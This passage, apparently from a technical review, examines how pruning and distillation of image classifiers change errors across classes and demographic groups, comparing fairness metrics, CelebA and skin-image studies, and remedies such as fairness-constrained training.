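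To look for an explanation inside the network, Blakeney and colleagues compared each pruned network's layers with those of the reference model using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). The method records a layer's activations on the same images in both networks, keeps the main directions of variation in each, and finds the combinations of these directions that correlate best. The distance between the two layers is 1 minus the average correlation.

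They found that networks whose features stayed closer to the reference model's tended to have a lower CEV, and concluded that this similarity explains why distillation reduces disparity. The table shows some of the networks pruned to 45% sparsity on the version of CIFAR-100 with 15 reduced classes. CEV is on the June 2021 scale, which expresses relative changes as percentages.

| Method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Output layer | CEV |
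|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 0.127 | 0.268 | 0.581 | 0.261 | 4,237 |
| Attention transfer | 0.044 | 0.104 | 0.475 | 0.142 | 1,956 |
| Output matching | 0.106 | 0.230 | 0.540 | 0.160 | 1,537 |
| Probabilistic transfer + output matching | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.495 | 0.128 | 903 |
| Attention transfer + output matching | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.480 | 0.122 | 852 |

At the output layer, the distance is 0.261 for pruning alone and 0.122 for the network with the lowest CEV. Across the ten networks in the experiment, the rank correlation between this distance and CEV is 0.77. For the three earlier blocks, the correlation is only 0.29, 0.37 and 0.41, which could easily arise by chance with ten networks.

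Blakeney and colleagues report strong correlations between feature distance and CEV at every level. Their main plot combines networks of different sparsity. Heavier pruning raises both measures, so the two could correlate even if neither affected the other.

Preserving the reference model's internal features is evidently not enough to keep CEV low, and attention transfer is the clearest example. Of the ten networks, the one trained with attention transfer alone stayed closest to the reference model in all three blocks, but its CEV was more than twice that of the network trained with both attention transfer and output matching. Output matching alone left the internal features much further from the reference model's but still gave a lower CEV than attention transfer alone.

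The stronger link at the output layer nearly restates the disparity, because CEV compares two networks' labels, which come directly from the output scores. If the scores were identical, both the distance and the CEV would be zero. Blakeney and colleagues acknowledge that the link at this layer is less surprising than the links at other layers.

SVCCA can also miss changes that greatly affect per-class errors. Correlation ignores constants, so adding 1 to the "dog" score of every image would leave the SVCCA distance at zero, even though the model would then misclassify many cats as dogs. A badly set constant caused most of the errors on threes in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. The distance is also a single number for a whole layer, so we can't use it to explain why bicycles lose more accuracy than apples.

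### Damage from the pruning recipe

Sometimes the way a network is pruned concentrates the added error in a few classes. Biswas traced most of the class damage in the traffic classifier to its tiny first layer. To confirm this, he varied how many weights remained in that layer while keeping the rest of the network at 80% sparsity. He then did the same to a fully connected network, which heavy pruning elsewhere had barely affected. The table shows how many of the 34 classes were damaged and how much the average F1 score fell.

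| First-layer weights left | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 2 classes, 0.013 | 4 classes, 0.058 |
| 96 | 4 classes, 0.055 | 13 classes, 0.178 |
| 38 | 17 classes, 0.271 | 18 classes, 0.323 |
| 10 | 25 classes, 0.526 | not tested |

This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between classes, because Biswas both prevented the damage and produced it in a previously resistant network.

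The collapsed network still held the information needed to tell the classes apart. For each collapsed class Biswas could measure, a simple classifier using the features just before the output separated it well from the others. The problem lay largely in batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using running averages collected during training. Fine-tuning had left a few of these averages badly wrong. When Biswas recalculated them from unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, the fall in F1 shrank from 0.271 to 0.039.

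Starvation of this kind is much less likely in the first layer of an image network. If pruning removes a share $s$ of the weights at random, a filter with $k$ weights keeps at least one of them with probability $1 - s^k$. The traffic classifier's filters have only three weights each, so about half of them stay connected at 80% sparsity. A typical first-layer filter for CIFAR images has 27 weights, nine for each colour channel, so 99.8% of such filters would stay connected at 80% sparsity and 94% at 90%. The problem returns only at extreme sparsity, with 42% connected at 98%. The first-layer filters of ResNet-50 have 147 weights each, and 95% of them would stay connected at 98% sparsity.

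Lost input connections therefore can't explain the disparities that Hooker and colleagues found on ImageNet. The calculation doesn't apply to the filter pruning that Blakeney and colleagues used, which removes whole filters regardless of how many weights they have.

The order in which a method removes filters can also affect how much error each class gains. In the two-class experiments by Yasui and colleagues, a pruning rule that accounted for accuracy reduced the damage to the weaker class, so part of that class's collapse came from how filters were selected rather than how many were removed.

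### Which properties of a class predict its loss

*Sparse but Not Simpler* compares several of these explanations on 100 ImageNet classes. At 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning and Wanda damaged largely the same classes (a rank correlation of 0.81), so the damage depends much more on the classes and the trained network than on which of the two methods is used. However, both methods use weight size, so the overlap might be smaller with a very different criterion.

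The study measured six properties that earlier work had linked to pruning damage: gradient norm, distance to the decision boundary, the network's confidence, number of training images, pixel entropy and accuracy before pruning. It also measured the size of each class's circuit, a small set of internal units that still reproduces the network's decisions about that class when all other units are fixed at their average activations. The average circuit contains 15% of the units.

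The table gives the predictors' rank correlations with the accuracy each class lost. Gradient norm was the best of the six earlier predictors in every case. The last column shows how strongly circuit size relates to the lost accuracy after controlling for all six.

| Pruned transformer | Gradient norm | Circuit size | Circuit size, allowing for the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, 90%, fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
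| Wanda, 90%, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Wanda, 90%, distilled | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Magnitude, 70%, no retraining | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Wanda, 70%, no retraining | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

These results give some support to Tran and colleagues' theory on nearly balanced data, but a rank correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the classes' ranks. The correlation may also overstate the relationship on new images, because the study calculated the gradients on the same 50 images per class that it used to measure the losses. Noise in the class accuracies has the opposite effect, weakening all the correlations. The comparison is a poor test of how a scarcity of training images affects a class, since most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of them.

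Circuit size predicts damage better, and a restoration experiment gives direct evidence that circuits matter. The study pruned the transformer to 70% sparsity without retraining, then restored some of the removed weights. Damage was measured as the fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number inside other classes' circuits, or between random units, undid at most 42%. Pruning had cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring that class's own circuit brought it back to 92%.

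The experiment identifies the weights through which pruning harms a class, but does not explain why some classes need larger circuits. Recognising a class with close neighbours or many exceptions might take more units, which would connect circuit size to the earlier explanations. Circuit size does correlate strongly with gradient norm, confidence and distance to the boundary (about 0.7 in absolute value).

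The result also depends on how the circuits are found. Training the circuits on images sorted by class instead of shuffled lowered the correlations in the last column to between 0.07 and 0.22. A stricter test involved predicting losses for classes left out of the fit. Adding circuit size to the six other properties clearly improved these predictions for magnitude pruning but not for Wanda.

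## When the affected groups are people

Fairness becomes an issue when the errors fall unevenly on groups of people and someone uses the network's output to make decisions about them. Knowing which classes lose accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether the loss is unfair. For example, pruning may raise the error rate more for shrews than for apples, but this doesn't harm the shrews.

False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. When a network screens photographs of moles for cancer, a false negative can delay treatment, while a false positive usually leads to another examination. When police search a database for a suspect's face, a false positive can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests that followed when officers treated possible matches as probable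 cause instead of as leads to investigate.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Two common measures compare groups when a network makes a yes-or-no prediction. Demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Equalized odds difference (EOD) compares error rates instead. It takes the gap in recall on the positive class and the gap in false positive rate, and keeps the larger one. If $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the correct answer and $A$ the group, then

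$$\mathrm{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a),$$

$$\mathrm{EOD} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left[\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)\right].$$

Suppose a smile detector is tested on 200 younger people, 100 of them smiling, and 100 older people, 40 of them smiling. In this example, compression changes the detector's results only for the older group.

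| Model | Younger: recall / FPR / labelled "smiling" | Older: recall / FPR / labelled "smiling" | DPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% / 10% / 50% | 85% / 15% / 43% | 7 points | 5 points |
| Compressed | 90% / 10% / 50% | 75% / 25% / 45% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Perfect | 100% / 0% / 50% | 100% / 0% / 40% | 10 points | 0 points |

The compressed model makes ten more mistakes on older people, and its EOD triples, but its DPD improves. The perfect model has the worst DPD of the three because fewer of the older people were smiling. DPD is more useful when the labels themselves may be unfair, as with past hiring decisions.

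EOD can also be misleading. If compression lowered the younger group's recall to 85% and raised its false positive rate to 15%, EOD would fall from the reference model's value to zero, even though neither group's error rates had improved. Each group's error rates therefore need to be reported alongside either measure.

### Hair colour by age and sex

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* is the most cited evidence that compression harms demographic groups. It studies ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. The table gives error rates before and after magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity, averaged over ten networks.

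| Group | FPR, unpruned → pruned | FNR, unpruned → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Younger people | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Older people | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |
| Younger men | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% |
| Older men | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% |

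(The paper's columns for younger and older women repeat those for all younger and all older people, apparently by mistake.)

The researchers emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and conclude that pruning sacrifices performance on rare groups to preserve overall performance. But the false negative rate rose more for women, by 40% (7.7 percentage points), than for men, by 8% (5.3 points).

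The published rates imply that a test set of 20,000 images would contain about 180 blond men and 2,500 blond women. Pruning would make the network miss about 10 more of these men and 190 more of these women, and wrongly label about 35 more men as blond. The gap between the sexes, measured by equalized odds, shrank slightly from 43.6 to 41.1 points. It was already large before pruning because the original network missed 63% of blond men.

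The evidence on age is more consistent. Both error rates rose more for older people than for younger ones, in relative terms and in percentage points, and the EOD grew from 3.1 to 4.6 points. The largest relative change was for older men, whose false positive rate doubled.

The paper gives exact subgroup rates only for unpruned networks and 95% sparsity. It plots the relative changes at other sparsities and reports that the disparities grow with heavier pruning. It also reports accuracy and the number of pruning identified exemplars (PIEs) for every setting.

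| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy | PIEs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 94.73% | – |
| 30% sparsity | 94.75% | 555 |
| 50% sparsity | 94.81% | 638 |
| 70% sparsity | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% sparsity | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% sparsity | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% sparsity | 90.98% | 8,754 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 94.65% | 404 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 94.65% | 414 |

Quantization changed fewer labels than even the lightest pruning. The paper states that quantization also amplifies bias, but it gives no false positive or false negative rates by group for quantized networks, so this claim has much less support than its claim about pruning.

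These PIE counts are best used only to compare settings. With two possible labels, the majority predictions of the pruned and unpruned networks can differ only on images that most networks in one of the two groups get wrong. At the reported accuracies, a test set of 20,000 could contain at most about 5,700 such images at 99% sparsity. The paper's count of 8,754 must therefore come from a larger set of images or contain an error.

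### Very sparse networks with little added bias

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion with the same dataset and architecture in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. They trained ResNet-18 to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once, including hair colour, smiling and eyeglasses, and pruned it to 80–99.5% sparsity.

Their main measure is bias amplification, which is how far a network exaggerates an existing link between an attribute and a group. If women make up 80% of the people who wear earrings in the test images but 84% of the people the network labels as wearing them, bias amplification is 4 percentage points. The researchers calculated it for sex, age, weight and pale skin. They also counted uncertain predictions, those with a probability between 10% and 90%.

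| Sparsity | Accuracy | Uncertain predictions | Bias amplification, sex | Bias amplification, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 13.9% | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 80% | 90.8% | 17.2% | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 95% | 91.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 98% | 91.5% | 23.7% | 2.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 99% | 91.5% | 25.6% | 3.4 points | 1.0 points |
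| 99.5% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |

Iofinova and colleagues conclude that bias does not increase significantly up to 90% to 95% sparsity but clearly increases above that. However, the averages show no sharp threshold. At 90% sparsity, bias amplification by sex was already about a quarter higher than in the unpruned network, though the increase was only 0.4 points. At 99.5%, it had more than doubled while accuracy remained above the unpruned level, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase.

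Some of the measured bias comes from cropping the photographs. People labelled the full images, but networks usually train on versions cropped to the face, where a necktie is often out of view. The network then has to predict the label from other cues, such as the person's age or sex. With uncropped photographs, bias amplification for neckties at 99.5% sparsity fell from 8.7 to 3.1 points.

### Why the two CelebA studies disagree

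Iofinova and colleagues' sparse networks lost no accuracy, while those in the 2020 study lost 1.3 points at 95% sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues attribute the difference to how they trained and pruned their networks. They trained for 100 passes through the data, while the 2020 study used 10,000 batches of 256 images, or about 16 passes. They also removed the smallest weights from anywhere in the network, whereas the 2020 study removed the same share from each layer.

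Training one network on many attributes also reduced bias amplification by sex. Among unpruned networks, it was 4 points for oval faces and 3 for big noses, compared with 15 and 11 when each network predicted only one attribute. Pruning the single-attribute networks hardly changed their bias amplification. The researchers suggest that learning many attributes forces a network to develop more varied features, and that heavy pruning removes this advantage. If so, replacing a shared network with separate ones could add more bias than pruning it would.

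The choice of measure matters at least as much. Bias amplification can also be calculated from the 2020 error rates. Women were about 93.2% of the blond people in that test set and 94.6% of the people the unpruned network labelled blond, a bias amplification of 1.4 points. At 95% sparsity, bias amplification was almost zero because women's share of the blond labels fell to about 93.2%, as the pruned network missed many more blond women and wrongly labelled more men as blond. The 2020 paper presents the extra false positives among men as harm to a rare group, but by the 2023 measure they make the network less stereotyped.

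In the later study, bias amplification for blond hair stayed at 2.4 points up to 90% sparsity and rose to 2.8 at 95%. If both studies had used this measure, only the earlier one would have reported an improvement. Comparing the two papers' conclusions is therefore hard without first deciding which errors matter in a particular use.

There is less evidence on faces outside CelebA. Stoychev and Gunes (2022) studied facial expression recognition in *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* and, according to Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, confirmed that compression can amplify existing gender bias. Tran and colleagues' UTKFace results are also relevant because each class was an ethnic group.

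### Distillation and smile detection

To test whether distillation changes fairness, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA, using a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. Smiling and unsmiling faces were equally common in the training data, but only 22% of the people were labelled "not young". The table compares results for the two age groups, averaged over five runs.

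| Network | Accuracy | EOD | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.09% | 4.69 points | 9.41 points |
| Plain student | 92.03% | 6.11 points | 10.60 points |
| Distilled student, $T=2$ | 92.14% | 5.67 points | 9.75 points |
| Distilled student, $T=5$ | 92.29% | 5.39 points | 9.30 points |
| Distilled student, $T=10$ | 92.57% | 4.98 points | 8.86 points |

The smaller network's EOD was 1.42 points higher than the teacher's, and distillation at $T=10$ removed about four fifths of that difference. This fits the finding on ImageNet that students distilled at this temperature resemble their teachers class by class. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 and above.

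The values varied by about 0.1 points or less between runs, so training noise is unlikely to explain the improvement. But all the networks used the same test images, and the improvement is small. If the improvement came entirely from recall on smiling older people, and about half of the older people in a 20,000-image test set were smiling, it would amount to roughly 25 photographs.

The paper also reports that distilled students can become fairer than their teachers. For age in this table, that holds for DPD but not EOD, and a lower DPD may not be an improvement. In the paper's experiment on Trifeature, a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, colour took the place of a demographic group. The teacher classified every test image correctly, so its EOD was zero, but its DPD was 3.64 points. The student distilled at $T=10$ had a lower DPD, 3.10 points, but got 7% of the images wrong, so it would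 be strange to call it fairer than the teacher.

A third measure, individual fairness, is based on how much a network's predictions differ between similar images, and lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.124 for the plain student to 0.070 at $T=10$. But a network that gave every face the same probability of smiling would score zero, so part of the improvement could reflect less extreme predictions.

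### A skin-image dataset where pruning did not widen the gap

Pruning does not always increase an existing disparity. In his University of Waterloo thesis, *Fair Compression of Machine Learning Vision Systems*, Meyer (2023) found that pruning harmed fairness on CelebA but not on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of about 16,500 photographs of skin conditions. *A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning* (Meyer and Wong, 2022) describes experiments on both datasets in detail.

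The researchers removed whole filters and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With two classes, this is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the CelebA hair-colour task, an unpruned ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.964 for men and 0.979 for women. In most of the experiments without the researchers' modified loss, the gap widened as pruning became heavier.

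For Fitzpatrick17k, the researchers trained networks to tell cancerous, benign and other skin conditions apart, using only images of light skin. They then tested the networks on images of medium and dark skin.

| Unpruned network | AUC, medium skin | AUC, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.819 | 0.733 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 0.852 | 0.752 |

The initial gap was five or six times as large as on CelebA, but pruning did not widen it. AUC changed more for medium skin, possibly because it had less room to fall on dark skin, where the networks were already closer to guessing. Although the gap was stable, these networks would have served people with dark skin badly even without pruning.

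Like average precision, AUC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. If pruning lowered every cancer score for dark skin equally, more cancers could fall below the threshold for a positive result while the AUC for dark skin stayed the same. The Fitzpatrick17k experiments therefore don't establish that false negative rates stayed equally stable.

Meyer and Wong also tested whether unequal representation explained the CelebA result by training a ResNet-18 on a small subset with equal numbers of men and women and of blond and non-blond people. The gap between the sexes still widened under pruning, though less than with the full training set. As with classes, balancing the data does not by itself even out the losses. Meyer concludes that the dataset influences whether pruning harms fairness, and that some pruning methods are more harmful than others.

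### Evidence from deployed systems

Twitter's former image-cropping system is a documented case of a compressed model whose results differed between demographic groups. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at, and Twitter centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. The company used pruning and distillation to make the model fast enough. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (2018) reports a tenfold speedup from this combination, with the same average performance as a leading network on a standard test.

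In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) audited Twitter's image-cropping system for the company after users complained that it favoured lighter-skinned people. For each comparison between two groups, they placed 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs side by side, one from each group, and recorded which person the model favoured. It favoured women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected under equal treatment.

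The audit can't show whether compression contributed, because it compares groups within the deployed model but doesn't compare that model with an uncompressed version. Other parts of the design clearly mattered, since the preference for white men over Black men reversed when Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pair first. They recommended replacing the automatic cropping with a method that gave users more control.

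Reports from 2026 describe disparities in face recognition, which compares faces with one another instead of assigning them to fixed classes. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in tests by the US standards agency. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Britain's police inspectorate found that the algorithm police use to search for suspects in stored images is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead.

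These findings show that the disparities exist and can affect people's lives, but not that compression caused them. Attributing any part of them to compression would require testing compressed and uncompressed versions of the same system on the same people. For now, the claim that compression harms particular groups in deployed classifiers is inferred from benchmarks, mainly CelebA. The celebrities in CelebA don't represent the public well in age or skin tone, and few real decisions depend on classifying someone's hair as blond.

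## Ways to reduce the disparity

The simplest way to protect weak classes is to prune less. A special remedy is worth using only if it protects them better than lighter pruning does at the same model size, and it should raise accuracy for the weakest classes instead of merely lowering it for the strongest. Some remedies also require a group label for each training image. The training labels already provide this when the groups are classes, but someone has to collect labels for age or ethnic groups.

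### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Gradient pruning instead removes the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the training loss $L$, whether an increase or a decrease. Setting a weight $\theta_i$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-\theta_i \nabla_i L$.

Good and colleagues noticed a conflict in the second rule. The training loss usually includes weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights, so part of the gradient reflects the penalty and has nothing to do with the network's errors. Their method, undecayed pruning, subtracts the penalty before estimating the change. The score of a weight becomes

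$$\left|-\theta_i \nabla_i L + \varepsilon\,\theta_i^2\right| .$$

The first term is the gradient-pruning estimate, and the second depends only on the weight's size. At a minimum of the training loss, every $\nabla_i L$ is zero. Only $\varepsilon\theta_i^2$ remains, which ranks the weights in the same order as magnitude pruning, so the two rules differ only when training stops before reaching a minimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, as in these experiments, weights of 0.10 and 0.09 with zero gradients score 5.0 and 4.05 millionths, so the smaller weight is pruned first. If the larger weight has a gradient of 0.00002, its score drops to 3.0 millionths and it is pruned first instead.

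The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a ResNet-56's recall across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, calculated from the published variances.

| Pruning rule | 75% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Magnitude | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Undecayed | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

Undecayed pruning had a significantly lower intensification slope than magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity and above, but not at 50% or 75%. Good and colleagues call the improvement minor, but the method needs only one extra gradient calculation and no group labels. Magnitude pruning was slightly more accurate in only 3 of 20 comparisons. Slopes tend to fall when accuracy rises, so part of the improvement may come from better pruning overall.

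Other pruning rules use the groups directly. FairGRAPE (2022) scores every weight by its importance to each group. When Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues ran its code on UTKFace for *Balancing Act* (2023), it took more than 90 hours. They also compared its published results on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled with seven ethnic groups, with ordinary gradual magnitude pruning. At 99% sparsity, both methods had about 65% accuracy, but the hardest-hit group lost 10.7 points more than the average with FairGRAPE and 2.1 points more with magnitude pruning. The two training setups may have differed, but the result suggests that a rule designed for fairness is not necessarily fairer.

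Sometimes a better compression procedure is enough to reduce the disparity, as when Biswas protected the first layer of his traffic classifier. The accuracy-aware rule of Yasui and colleagues also helps the weaker class, but they tested it only on two-class tasks and without retraining.

### Changing the training loss

A developer can also keep the pruning rule and change what the network learns while it adapts. Tran and colleagues begin with their theory, in which gradient norm and curvature limit how much loss pruning can add to each group. Their full remedy minimises the training loss $J$ while requiring both quantities to be the same for every group $a$ as for the whole dataset:

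$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad\text{such that}\quad \|g_a\| = \|g\|,\;\; \lambda(H_a) = \lambda(H) \;\text{ for all } a .$$

Calculating the gradients and curvature for every group at every training step takes more than ten times as long as using a simpler version, which requires only that each group's average loss equal the overall average, $J_a = J$. Groups with similar losses also tend to have similar gradients and curvature. Both versions turn each requirement into a penalty whose weight grows as long as the group differs from the whole.

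Tran and colleagues report that the full version is fairer, but their per-class accuracies give a more mixed result when disparity is measured as the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes.

| Task | Full version: accuracy, gap | Equal losses: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 85.7%, 12.7 points | 79.5%, 19.7 points |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3%, 1.3 points | 98.6%, 2.5 points |
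| Gender (UTKFace) | 85.7%, 4.6 points | 85.2%, 2.3 points |
| Age, nine groups (UTKFace) | 39.5%, 72.8 points | 39.0%, 71.4 points |

The equal-loss version had the smaller gap on both face tasks, but neither version was close to equally accurate across age groups. The full version recognised 86% of one group and 13% of another.

The gap can also shrink because the best group's accuracy falls. In Tran and colleagues' small network for classifying ethnicity, requiring equal losses after pruning to 90% sparsity cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. These figures imply that the best group lost at least 3.7 points and that the lowest group accuracy can have risen by at most 4.7. At 70% sparsity, the same remedy lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points and slightly widened the gap.

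Meyer and Wong need no group labels because they use the original network's confidence to find the images at risk. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the original network gives to the correct class of image $i$. The image's weight in the loss is

$$w_i = m + (1 - p_i)^{\gamma},$$

where $m$ is a minimum weight and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as confidence rises. With $m = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1$, an image with a probability of 10% counts about four times as much as one with 99%.

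The loss also trains the pruned network to match the original network's probabilities on images the original classified correctly, and to predict the true label on images it misclassified. Without this correction, the loss would give the largest weights to copying the original's worst mistakes.

Meyer and Wong tested the loss on the CelebA hair-colour task with AutoBot, a method that learns which filters to keep. The next table shows the area under the ROC curve for a ResNet-18 pruned to about 67 million operations per image, 1/22 of the original.

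| Network | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.964 | 0.979 |
| Pruned, usual loss | 0.836 | 0.953 |
| Pruned, weighted loss | 0.944 | 0.972 |

Both groups gained, and men gained more. The weights seem to matter less than the corrected targets, which alone had almost as large an effect as both changes together. Both changes worked better when used in retraining as well as pruning. The corrected targets also have no settings to tune, which makes them an attractive first step.

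The benefit did not extend to every network. With a second pruning method, the weighted loss did not help a VGG-16 on CelebA, and it made little difference on photographs of skin conditions. Pruning had not widened the gap much in either case. Meyer and Wong conclude that their loss limits bias introduced by pruning but does not correct bias in the original network.

Joseph and colleagues also use the original network as a guide, but they mix three ordinary terms:

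$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{label}} + \beta\,L_{\text{score}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{prediction}} .$$

The first term is the usual loss on the true labels, the second is the squared difference between the two networks' scores, and the third uses the original network's predicted class as the label. The experiments compared fixed equal weights, weights learned during training, and weights that adapt to how fast each term is falling. The simplest choice, equal weights on the true labels and the scores, worked best.

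On ImageNet, matching scores alone reduced changed predictions the most, by a factor of 2.4, but it also prevented useful corrections. Adding the true labels raised the number of changed predictions from 1,890 to 2,911 and accuracy from 76.13% to 76.48%, the highest accuracy among the three losses compared. This mixture introduced 704 new errors and corrected about 939, a figure calculated from the accuracies.

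There is less evidence about individual classes. On CIFAR-10, Joseph and colleagues found that compression affected cats especially badly, and that several mixtures that included score matching largely preserved the original gap between classes. Score matching can also make results worse. Used alone on a large ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, it raised the number of changed images from 472 to 576 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

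### A limit on each class's extra loss

Hashemizadeh and colleagues set the limit on accuracy itself. Let $\Delta_g$ be the number of percentage points that group $g$ loses when the network is pruned, and $\Delta$ the loss over all images. The excess gap is

$$\psi_g = \Delta_g - \Delta,$$

and training has to keep $\psi_g \le \varepsilon$ for every group, where $\varepsilon$ is now the tolerance. In the cat, dog and truck example, overall accuracy falls by 1.3 points and cat recall by 10, so cats have an excess gap of 8.7 points. A tolerance of 2 points would rule that network out. Dogs gained accuracy, which the limit allows.

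Training enforces the limit in a loop.

1. The pruned network classifies a batch of training images, and the method stores whether each answer was right.
2. For each group, it calculates the excess gap from the 40 most recent answers.
3. Each group has a multiplier $\lambda_g$, which starts at zero and changes to $\max(0,\ \lambda_g + \eta(\psi_g - \varepsilon))$. It grows while the group exceeds the limit and shrinks otherwise. The step size $\eta$ sets the speed.
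4. The network's weights then change to reduce the ordinary loss plus each group's excess loss times its multiplier.

The last step uses the loss because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it has no useful gradient. The multipliers are still based on actual accuracy. The stored answers matter because a batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images contains only one or two from a typical class. Even with 40 answers, a single mistake changes a class's accuracy by 2.5 points, which is more than some of the limits. With 100 separate limits on CIFAR-100, the median training run took only 2% longer.

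On CIFAR-100 training images, the limit reduced the largest excess gap from 3.0 to 1.6 points at 92.5% sparsity, within the tolerance of 2. At 95% sparsity, it reduced the gap from 11.1 to 5.7 points, slightly above a tolerance of 5. On unseen images, the limit had almost no effect.

| CIFAR-100 sparsity | Largest gap, training images: usual → limited | Largest gap, test images: usual → limited |
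|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 → 0.4 points | 12.9 → 12.5 points |
| 92.5% | 3.0 → 1.6 points | 14.3 → 13.8 points |
| 95% | 11.1 → 5.7 points | 15.6 → 14.8 points |

The test results varied by one to three points between the five runs, so none of these improvements is clear. Hashemizadeh and colleagues say that every method they tried, including their own, fails to reduce the disparity on unseen data.

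One cause is that the network pruned to 90% classified 99.9% of its training images correctly (first row), so ordinary fine-tuning already met the limit and the multipliers had almost nothing to correct. Measuring the gaps on images held out from training would give the method a better signal but leave fewer images for training.

Chance also inflates the measured differences between classes. Suppose each class has 100 test images, and pruning typically changes 13 answers from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Even if every class had the same true loss in accuracy, the measured losses would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and the largest of 100 class losses would usually be about 11 points above the average. Much of the 12.9-point gap could therefore be noise, which no training method can remove.

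The face results are more encouraging than the general conclusion. The researchers pruned a small convolutional network, MobileNet-V2, that predicted ethnicity on UTKFace. At 92.5% sparsity, training recall for the smallest group, Others, was 69.4% with the usual fine-tuning and 95.4% with the limit. The next table gives test recall.

| Group | Original | 90%: usual → limited | 92.5%: usual → limited |
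|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 86.5% → 86.6% | 86.3% → 85.5% |
| Black | 87.9% | 83.3% → 84.2% | 83.8% → 83.0% |
| Asian | 88.5% | 84.2% → 85.6% | 84.6% → 84.6% |
| Indian | 80.7% | 74.6% → 77.7% | 73.8% → 76.3% |
| Others | 29.2% | 28.8% → 29.1% | 28.5% → 31.8% |

At 90% sparsity, average recall rose in all five groups, perhaps because the limit also reduced overfitting. The improvement for the Indian group is much larger than the variation between runs at both sparsities, while the changes for Others are less certain. But the original network recognised only 29% of the Others group in new photographs, and a pruned network that did no better would still meet a limit based on the original's accuracy.

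Equalizing losses across groups can therefore help the weakest group more than limiting excess gaps does. On FairFace at 99% sparsity, Hashemizadeh and colleagues' version of the equal-loss method raised test recall for the Latino group, the original network's weakest, from 50.9% to 54.8%, with almost the same overall accuracy. With the limit on excess gaps, recall for that group was 50.3%. So developers have to decide whether to preserve the original differences between groups or reduce them.

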